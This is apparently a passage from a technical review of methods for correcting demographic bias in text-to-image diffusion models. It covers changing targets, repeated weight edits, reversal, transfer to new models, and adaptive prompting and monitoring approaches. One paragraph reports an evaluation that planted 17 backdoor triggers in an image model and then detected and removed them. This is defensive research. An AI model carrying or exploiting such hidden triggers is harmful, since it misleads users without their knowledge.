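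Some fixes to the backbone also work this way. DebiasDiff has one adapter per category, and Jiang and colleagues tested it with gender targets of equal shares and of 20% men and 80% women. The unmodified model's images were twice as far from the uneven target as from the equal one, but the adapters brought the distance close to zero for both. Uneven racial shares were harder to reach. For a target of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the adapters lowered the distance from 0.497 to 0.150, compared with 0.095 for equal shares. UCE, which writes the ratio into the weights, removed only about a third of the distance to either gender target.

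SANER and DeAR have no ratio to change, because their losses treat all categories alike. A developer could add unequal weights to either loss, but would then have to experiment to find which weights produce which shares.

Adding a category is hardest for methods that need labels. DeAR groups FairFace's age brackets into four ranges, so splitting one of them might only require regrouping existing labels and retraining. But FairFace has no labels for a third gender category, so someone would have to relabel the 86,700 training photographs, and a face doesn't reveal whether a person is non-binary. SANER avoids this problem because its program creates the categories by swapping words. Hirota and colleagues tested it on only two genders but consider it applicable to non-binary ones. ITI-GEN needs few photographs, but its training compares every pair of categories within an attribute, so adding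 a third category raises the number of pairs from one to three. The six skin tones that Zhang and colleagues used make fifteen pairs.

With DeAR, training a new module for a new attribute and adding it to the old ones lowered object-recognition accuracy by about 11 percentage points compared with a joint residual. Jiang and colleagues warn that a new adapter can disturb earlier ones, so they penalise overlap between the new adapter's vectors and those of the old ones. The parity distance for gender and race combined was 0.047 with this penalty and 0.143 without it. The old adapters do not need to be changed, but the developer needs access to them when training the new one.

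Exceptions are easiest to make when the fix is a separate part that the software can skip. As Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023) point out in *Instructing Text-to-Image Generation Models on Fairness*, any user can set up Fair Diffusion's lookup table, so removing an entry creates an exception. With UCE, every prompt passes through the edited matrices, so the software would have to load the original ones for "a Viking", which is feasible because the matrices make up only about 2% of Stable Diffusion 1.4. With every method, it is harder to recognise all the prompts that an exception should cover.

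Sakurai and Sato also call retraining "time and resource intensive". This is true of a whole backbone but not of the smallest modules. ITI-GEN takes about five minutes to train per attribute. DeAR trains a small classifier for 10 epochs and a single linear layer for at most 30, and keeps CLIP's weights frozen.

Testing the result can take far longer. A margin of error of 5 percentage points requires about 385 images per prompt, or 38,500 for 100 occupations. Generating them would take about 35 hours at 3.3 seconds per image, the speed that the *LightFair* timings imply for 50 steps. Changing the ratio also requires much of this testing, even when it requires no training.

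### A repaired model under a new definition

Suppose a fix produces exactly 50% women and 50% men, so its parity distance is zero. The developer then adopts a third category of gender presentation and a target of one third for each. If the model never shows the third category, its distance becomes

√((1/2 − 1/3)² + (1/2 − 1/3)² + (0 − 1/3)²) ≈ 0.41

Under the old definition, an unrepaired model with an 80/20 split had a distance of 0.42. By this measure, changing the definition has undone nearly all of the repair.

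The repair still has some value, because the unrepaired model would have a distance of 0.59 under the new definition. But an even split is already the best ratio for two categories, so changing the ratio cannot bring the distance below 0.41 while the third category is missing. The developer needs new tokens, a new adapter or whatever else the method uses to produce a category.

The size of the jump depends on the number of categories and on the target. If a model shows k categories equally often and the new definition adds one more with an equal share, the distance is 1/√(k(k + 1)). Adding an eighth race category to seven balanced ones would give a distance of 0.13. If the target is based on population shares, the jump can be close to zero. With a target of 2% for the third gender category and 49% for each of the other two, the distance would be only 0.02, even though the model would still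 never show the third group. A small distance is therefore a poor reason to postpone an update, and a developer should also check each group's share.

The measuring tool has to change as well. A classifier that can only answer "man" or "woman" would still give a distance of zero.

### Editing the same weights again

When a fix has changed the model's weights, a developer can apply the next change on top of it or go back to the original model. The evidence on repeated changes comes from studies of erasing artists' styles, objects or celebrities, or of updating facts. None of these studies involves revising a bias fix, but some use the same editing methods as bias fixes.

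Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference*, made Stable Diffusion 1.4 forget 100 celebrities one after another, each time replacing the celebrity with the generic word "person". After 100 UCE edits, the CLIPScore for unrelated everyday captions fell from 26.5 to 13.2. For 100 other celebrities whom Stable Diffusion was supposed to remember, a vision-language model correctly named the person in 71% of the generated pictures before the edits and in none afterward. In the sample images, an ordinary scene also turned into black or noise.

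UCE works much better when it makes many changes at once than when it makes them one by one. When Gandikota and colleagues erased 100 artists' styles in a single edit, CLIPScore fell only from 31.3 to 30.1. In Wu and colleagues' test, erasing 100 styles one by one lowered it from 26.5 to 14.0. Using a single edit may not explain the whole difference, since Gandikota and colleagues also protected about 900 other artists.

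Wu and colleagues explain the collapse with a short calculation. A single edit to one word adds a matrix of the form αβᵀ to the weights. After N edits, the output for an unrelated prompt vector c has shifted by

Σᵢ αᵢ (βᵢ·c)

Here βᵢ·c is how strongly the prompt activates edit i, and αᵢ is the direction in which that edit moves the output. Suppose each of 100 edits shifts the output by 0.1. The total shift has length 1 if the directions are all perpendicular and 10 if they are all the same.

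Their method, CEASE, limits the build-up in two ways. It keeps the output for "person" fixed, because many prompts resemble that word and every edit would otherwise disturb them slightly. When it detects interference, it also removes the main output directions of earlier edits from the new one. After 100 edits, CLIPScore was still 26.2, and the judge recognised 66% of the celebrities meant to be kept. Almost all of this benefit came from fixing "person". The paper also states that, in the test with artists' styles, CEASE reduced FID for unrelated captions by 73% relative to the strongest earlier method, which it takes to be SPEED. Sculpting Memory, another earlier method in that test, had a lower FID than CEASE (42.5 against 50.3) but did more damage to the styles meant to be kept.

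Bias edits might accumulate in a similar way, because the edits for all occupations use the same few attribute words. Some would cancel out, as when one edit moves CEOs towards women and another moves nurses towards men. CEASE could work poorly for revising a ratio, because a new target for CEOs requires another shift between "male" and "female", and the method may block that direction to protect the old edit.

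When a definition of bias changes, the old edit has to be overridden, whereas an edit that erases a concept should last. *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information* (2026), for example, counts it as a success that an erased style never reappears after later requests.

Fine-tuning can fail even sooner. In *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Lee, Mai and colleagues (2025) used two existing methods to remove 12 styles or 12 objects from a version of Stable Diffusion. When they started each removal from the last edited model, the model soon lost styles and objects they hadn't tried to remove. When they instead went back to the original weights each time and removed all the concepts so far together, the model kept far more of those other styles and objects. Repeated editing also moved the weights much further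 from the original. Extra training alone doesn't explain the gap, which remained when both approaches used 2,100 training steps to remove six concepts. *Editing Massive Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) likewise reports that after 30 edits, fine-tuning methods no longer preserved other concepts.

Some methods can edit a model repeatedly without causing a collapse. *ReFACT*, which changes one layer of the text encoder, scored only slightly lower after up to 90 edits in a row, though one edit that turned carnations into foxgloves weakened after 20. EmbEdit, which changes only a word's stored vector, also kept working over dozens of edits. Both make narrow changes, so fewer side effects probably accumulate.

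For a bias fix, restarting from the original weights is usually the safer choice, and it repeats less training than restarting does in concept erasure. The list of erased concepts keeps growing, so each restart must erase all the earlier ones again. If each request adds one concept and each concept takes the same training time, restarting for each of 12 requests takes 1 + 2 + … + 12 = 78 units of training instead of 12. A new definition of bias replaces the old one, so a restart has to implement only the current definition.

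### Undoing a fix

A separate module is the easiest fix to undo. The operator can remove ITI-GEN's tokens, SANER's added network or DeAR's residual and get exactly the original behaviour back. Anyone with a copy of the model can just as easily remove a fix that its developer wanted to keep.

An adapter stays removable only as long as it stays separate. DebiasDiff adds an adapter's matrix ΔW to the layer's weights:

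W′ = W + α · ΔW

A developer who permanently merges an adapter into the original weights can later undo the merge by subtracting α · ΔW, apart from small rounding errors. Someone who receives only the merged weights, W′, can't tell which part came from the adapter, so they need the original weights to undo it. Merging also commits the model to one category, so a model with a merged "female" adapter would mostly generate women instead of drawing evenly between categories.

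TIME and UCE overwrite matrices, but their edits are often reversible too. Each destination is an output of the old matrix, so the formula amounts to W′ = W · M, where M depends only on the edited and protected word vectors and the chosen strengths. A developer who has kept those can recover the old matrix by computing W = W′ · M⁻¹, if M has an inverse. In the two-dimensional example for TIME, M was [1, 0; 0.45, 1], and its inverse is [1, 0; −0.45, 1]. UCE's loop makes several such edits, so the developer would need a record of every round. Keeping a copy of the original matrices is simpler. Full retraining can be undone only by restoring a saved copy of the model.

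A developer might also want to undo a fix partly, for example by setting the weights halfway between those of the original and repaired models. Lee and colleagues tried such mixtures with models that had a concept erased. For many concepts, the pictures hardly changed over a wide range of mixtures and then abruptly lost the concept. The share of pictures showing each gender could change more gradually, since pictures from different seeds may switch gender at different points, but a halfway mixture would not necessarily produce half the correction.

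### Moving a fix to a new base model

New base models come out often, and they can make a fix obsolete even if the definition of bias stays the same. Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 came out in 2022, SDXL in 2023 and Stable Diffusion 3 in 2024. Over the same three years, the US government revised its race categories once. Sakurai and Sato leave this problem out of their argument, although they ran into it themselves. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 for their comparison because the older methods' settings and text encoders didn't fit the newest models.

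A fix can move only to a model that uses the same kind of vectors. ITI-GEN trains its tokens using CLIP but not the backbone, so they also work with ControlNet, an add-on that lets users specify things like a person's pose, and with the image editor InstructPix2Pix. Both build on Stable Diffusion and accept the same token vectors. SANER's added network can also work with any generator that uses the same CLIP text encoder. DeAR trained a new classifier and residual for each model it corrected, including CLIP, FLAVA and BLIP.

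Jiang and colleagues report the best transfer between versions. Their adapters, trained on Stable Diffusion 2.1, gave a gender parity distance of 0.003 on that version and at most 0.008 on versions 1.4, 1.5 and 2.0. But all four versions date from 2022 and use a U-Net.

The fixes have transferred much less successfully to diffusion transformers. In *LightFair*'s own test, its method hardly changed the gender skew, although the paper describes the method as equally applicable to these models. ITI-GEN brought only a small gain on Stable Diffusion 3, and UCE needs one fixed vector for each word, which diffusion transformers don't provide.

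The materials used to build a fix stay useful longer than its trained weights. A developer can reuse ITI-GEN's photographs, SANER's word lists, DeAR's labels, UCE's target ratios and the test prompts with a new model. If only the repaired weights were saved, the next developer has to reconstruct the definition of bias as well as the fix.

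## Can a fix adapt without being rebuilt?

Wan and colleagues ended their 2024 survey by proposing mitigation that would keep changing for as long as a model is in use. They argued that correcting the biases known today isn't enough, because ideas of bias change over time. They suggested monitoring a model's outputs in real time and using continuous feedback to adjust its parameters automatically. Several teams have since automated parts of this, mostly by changing the prompt instead of the parameters.

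### Listing what the prompt leaves open

FairT2I, the method of Sakurai and Sato, needs no training and no fixed list of attributes. It works in three steps:

1. A language model reads the prompt and lists the attributes that the image model will have to fill in, with possible values for each.
2. The program draws values from a distribution that the developer has chosen, such as equal shares or labour statistics.
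3. A second language model works these values into the prompt, and the image model generates the picture.

For "a headshot of a psychologist", Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nine attributes, including gender, race, age, clothing, facial hair and setting. With Fair Diffusion, a person has to write such a list. Equal shares don't suit every attribute. The values for facial hair were "beard", "mustache" and "clean-shaven", so if the program chose among them equally and independently of gender, two thirds of the women would get a beard or moustache, unless the second language model left it out.

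Sakurai and Sato tested FairT2I on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 50 occupations and 200 images for each. They compared it with the original model, EntiGen and Fair Diffusion, using classifiers trained on FairFace. FairT2I came closest to equal shares for both gender and race. They report that it also outperformed the other methods when the target was US labour statistics, but that test covered only five occupations. Both tests measured only gender and race, so they don't show whether balancing the other listed attributes is useful.

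In a separate test on Stable Diffusion 3.5, 20 people rated sets of nine images on a five-point scale. For occupations, the average diversity rating rose from 2.79 to 3.92 when GPT-4o listed the attributes, and to 3.75 when the open model DeepSeek-V3 did. Image quality ratings hardly changed. Ratings for how well the images followed the prompt fell slightly, from 4.08 to 3.79 with GPT-4o and 3.93 with DeepSeek-V3.

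### Why the program should draw only once

Sakurai and Sato justify the method with a formula that doesn't hold for real images. Let x be the noisy picture, y the prompt and z the attribute. At each step, a diffusion model needs the direction in which x becomes more probable, written ∇ log p(x | y). Differentiating the mixture formula gives

∇ log p(x | y) = Σ_z p(z | x, y) · ∇ log p(x | z, y)

The weights p(z | x, y) depend on the partly generated image. Once a woman's face has started to form, the weight for "female" is close to one. Sakurai and Sato instead use p(z | y), which stays the same throughout generation. They assume that the image and the attribute are independent given the prompt, which would make the two sets of weights equal. But then p(x | z, y) would also be the same for every z, so "female doctor" and "male doctor" would produce the same images, and changing the weights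 would have no effect.

Suppose, in a one-dimensional example, that there are equal numbers of pictures of men and women, with the men clustered around −1 and the women around +1, and that a partly generated picture is at 0.8. Early on, when noise spreads both clusters widely (a standard deviation of 3), the correct weights are 54% for "female" and 46% for "male", so fixed weights of 50% are nearly right. Later, when the standard deviation is 0.5, the correct weight for "female" is 99.8%, and the picture should move towards +1. Fixed weights would pull it towards 0, where there are hardly any pictures of either kind.

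FairT2I avoids this problem in practice because it draws z once, before generation starts, and keeps it in the prompt at every step. This needs no independence assumption. Sakurai and Sato describe the single draw as a rough estimate of their weighted sum and suggest that more draws would make it more accurate, but averaging several draws at each step would bring back the pull towards the middle.

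The procedure still assumes that naming a category changes nothing else, but the *BiasIG* benchmark found that naming a race can also shift the gender balance.

### Stating the target openly

Nizam and Davis also rewrite the prompt, but they make the target visible. When a user chooses national or worldwide figures, GPT-4o supplies each group's share, along with its sources and a confidence score. The program saves these in a file that anyone can check later. It then divides the images among the groups in proportion to the target instead of picking a group at random for each image. With 50 images and a target of 20% for one group, exactly ten prompts name that group, so there is no sampling error in how groups are assigned to prompts.

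If GPT-4o finds no reliable figures for a prompt, such as "a happy person", the program uses equal shares of the six Fitzpatrick skin types as its target. Users can set a different default.

Nizam and Davis tested 30 occupations, with 50 images for each before and after the change. Their error score is the square of the parity distance, measured across light, medium and dark skin. When the target was equal shares for the groups that GPT-4o listed, the average error on Realistic Vision, a variant of Stable Diffusion, fell from 0.129 to 0.030. If the two less common skin tones had equal shares, the most common one would have fallen from 63% of images to 47%, compared with an ideal of 33%. The error also fell on SDXL Turbo (from 0.147 to 0.013), Stable Diffusion 1.5 (from 0.039 to 0.012) and DALL·E 2 (from 0.029 to 0.007). The method needed no preparation for any of these models, whereas fixes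 that change internal parts often fail to transfer to other models.

EntiGen and ITI-GEN made the skew worse on Realistic Vision, with errors of 0.378 and 0.335 respectively. With EntiGen, 78% of the people in high-status occupations had dark skin. Nizam and Davis suggest that captions in the training data mention dark skin more often than light skin, so the model responds strongly to descriptions of dark skin and weakly to descriptions of light skin. Their own method controls how many prompts name each group, but it still depends on the model following those prompts, so their claim that it meets the target "regardless of the model's internal tendencies" goes too far.

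GPT-4o's figures are another weak point. The 0.82 confidence score for its doctor shares is the model's own estimate. Nizam and Davis acknowledge that the figures may be wrong and that any errors would carry over into the images.

### Instructions the user doesn't see

Many newer image generators have a built-in language model that interprets the prompt before generation. The language model follows a system prompt, a fixed set of instructions from the developer, for example to add details about colour and composition. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) found that four such generators, including Qwen-Image and FLUX.2, had more skewed output on average than four that use only CLIP or T5 encoders. The two groups differ in many other ways, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the language model is the cause.

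Removing the system prompt provides more direct evidence. This weakened the gender associations in the text embeddings, and far fewer gendered terms appeared when the researchers had the language model turn its embeddings back into words, but the images changed much less.

Their method, FairPro, has the built-in language model write a new system prompt for each request. The language model first identifies stereotypes the request might trigger, then writes instructions to vary only what the user left open. The table shows the average skew across gender, age, ethnicity and appearance for prompts that name only an occupation. Zero means the categories have equal shares, and one means all images fall in one category.

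| | Qwen-Image | SANA 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Default system prompt | 0.859 | 0.857 |
| No system prompt | 0.845 | 0.847 |
| Same fairness instructions for every request | 0.880 | 0.872 |
| User's prompt rewritten, default system prompt kept | 0.850 | 0.862 |
| FairPro | 0.804 | 0.746 |

FairPro did best and added only 5% to generation time on Qwen-Image and 23% on SANA 1.5. But the images remained heavily skewed. With ten images per prompt, a perfectly balanced model would score about 0.3 by chance.

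Park and colleagues conclude that rewriting the user's prompt is not enough. Their example rewrite changes "A doctor" to "A healthcare professional in diverse settings", which doesn't name a gender or an ethnicity. FairT2I and target-based prompting assign a category to each image, so this result is little evidence for or against them, but it does suggest that general requests for diversity are a weak remedy.

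Researchers could remove and replace the system prompts of Qwen-Image and SANA because both models are open. If the provider of a closed service such as Gemini keeps such instructions secret, outsiders can't tell which definition of bias applies.

### Counting images as the service produces them

*Conditional Fairness for Generative AIs* (Cheng, Ruess and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to Wan and colleagues' idea of real-time monitoring. Its program monitors the sequence of images that a service produces for all its users and intervenes only when a group has been absent for too long. The rule applies to a chosen subject, such as successful business leaders.

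Each category has a deadline β, the largest number of relevant images that may pass before the category appears again. Each category's counter starts at β. After every relevant image, the program resets the counter of the category shown and subtracts one from the others. When k counters have reached k, there are just enough images left to show each of those categories once, so the program adds to the next prompt an instruction to show one of them. The program doesn't change prompts that concern another subject or already name a category.

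In one example with four groups and a deadline of 50 images for each, the generator draws 47 Asian business leaders in a row. The counters for the other three groups have fallen to 3, so the program requests those groups in the next three images. This meets every deadline, yet 94% of the 50 images show the same group. A deadline of β images guarantees each group a minimum share of only 1/β. Guaranteeing each of the four groups at least 20% would require β = 5, and β = 4 would force a strict rotation.

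Changing the target therefore means changing a few numbers, and unequal deadlines give groups unequal minimum shares. But the guarantee covers the service as a whole, so someone who asks for four pictures may still get four pictures of the same group because the missing groups appeared in other people's pictures.

Cheng and colleagues also used this measure to examine existing systems. When ChatGPT with DALL·E 3 drew successful business leaders, a deadline of about 5 images covered the longest gap between images of the same gender. For poor people, the deadline had to be between 13 and 20 images because women appeared rarely. This supports their argument that a fairness rule needs to specify the subject.

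They give much less evidence for the correction itself. One row of images from the Chinese system GLM-4 shows overweight people, almost all of them white, and another shows a more varied set with the correction. They report no rates. When they argue that the program never misses a deadline, they also assume that the generator always follows the added instruction, which is doubtful when the instruction goes against a strong stereotype.

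### Finding biases that nobody listed

InvDiff looks for unknown biases in the training images. Hou, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *InvDiff*, start with a model that has already learned a skew. The program sorts its training images into groups so that the model's denoising error differs as much as possible between them. If most landbirds in the data appear on land, for example, the few on water may be harder for the model to denoise and end up in a group of their own. The program then trains a small guidance module to lower the average error while making the errors of the groups more equal:

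loss = average error + λ · variance of the error between groups

The original model stays unchanged, and nobody has to label the images. Hou and colleagues tested this on versions of Stable Diffusion they had fine-tuned on deliberately skewed image collections. In the table, zero means equal shares.

| Skew in the training images | Before | InvDiff without labels | InvDiff with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
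| Type of bird and background | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Gender and hair colour | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| Gender and race | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.11 |

For gender and hair colour, 0.70 still corresponds to an 85/15 split. Hou and colleagues explain that celebrity photographs contain many other patterns, such as glasses and hats, and that without labels the method has to deal with all of them at once. They show that it also reduced some of these other skews. But without labels, users can't specify which skews matter. They can't set a target either, so they can't apply a new definition of bias, and a new collection of images requires new training.

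*AutoDebias* (Cai, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) detects bias automatically, then fine-tunes the image model to reduce it. A vision-language model examines up to ten images from one prompt, lists features that recur without being requested, and suggests alternatives to each. Fine-tuning runs for 500 steps, and in every third step CLIP checks new images and the loss rewards the alternatives.

The test used 17 backdoors, which are associations an attacker trains into a model. In one, any prompt with both "president" and "writing" produced a bald man. With ten images, the detector found the planted feature 91.6% of the time. Fine-tuning lowered the average rate at which these features appeared from about 90% to between 12% and 20%, depending on which of three vision-language models evaluated the images.

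Ordinary social bias is harder to detect this way. AutoDebias acts only if a feature's share exceeds its expected share by more than 60 percentage points. If men are expected to make up 50% of doctors, an all-male set exceeds that share by only 50 points, so AutoDebias would do nothing. A lower threshold would catch this but cause more false alarms.

The judges also disagreed widely about race. After Cai and colleagues applied UCE to the model with a planted racial bias, two judges found the bias in at least 95% of images and the third in 1.7%. A system that used one of these judges to check for bias could keep correcting a bias that was gone, or miss one that was still there. AutoDebias also changes the weights for each new bias, so it automates the rebuilding instead of avoiding it. Many such updates could cause the same damage as other kinds of repeated fine-tuning.

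### Whose definition does the language model apply?

Using a language model to list the attributes still requires a definition of bias. In Sakurai and Sato's results on Stable Diffusion 3.5, the lists varied widely with the choice of language model. For 131 occupations, GPT-4o listed "female", "male" and "non-binary" 109 times, while DeepSeek-V3 did so 13 times. For 35 occupations, DeepSeek-V3 listed only one gender, so there was no other gender to balance it against.

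The images of nurses show the effect. Sakurai and Sato generated 210 for each version and labelled them by comparing them with reference pictures of 54 combinations of ethnicity and gender. At least 94% of the nurses in the original images were women. With DeepSeek-V3, the share was still at least 94%, although far fewer of the women were white. With GPT-4o, at least 45% of the nurses were men. So replacing the language model, or perhaps just updating it, can change the definition of bias without anyone deciding to.

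The list of races depended more on the instructions, which included an example with seven entries: white, black, Asian, Latino, indigenous, mixed-race and other. GPT-4o returned exactly these seven for 130 of the 131 occupations, and DeepSeek-V3 for 129. The models probably copied the example, so a person in effect wrote the list. It had no Middle Eastern category. A developer could add one in a few words, but would first have to notice that it was missing.

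Another objection is that rewriting the prompt leaves the image model's associations in place. The model may fail to show the requested category or may portray it through clichés, and anyone who uses the model without the rewriting step gets the original skew. Nizam and Davis accept this and describe their method as a complement to changes in training. If a service controls every prompt, the limitation matters more for how images portray each group than for how often each group appears.

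Someone also has to choose the target. Nizam and Davis leave this to the user, but many users will never change a setting, so the default will usually apply. Setting that default requires a value judgment. For "a person suspected of a crime", the original model generated mostly people with darker skin. Nizam and Davis rejected US arrest records as a target because the records partly reflect how the police operate, and used equal shares of each skin type instead.
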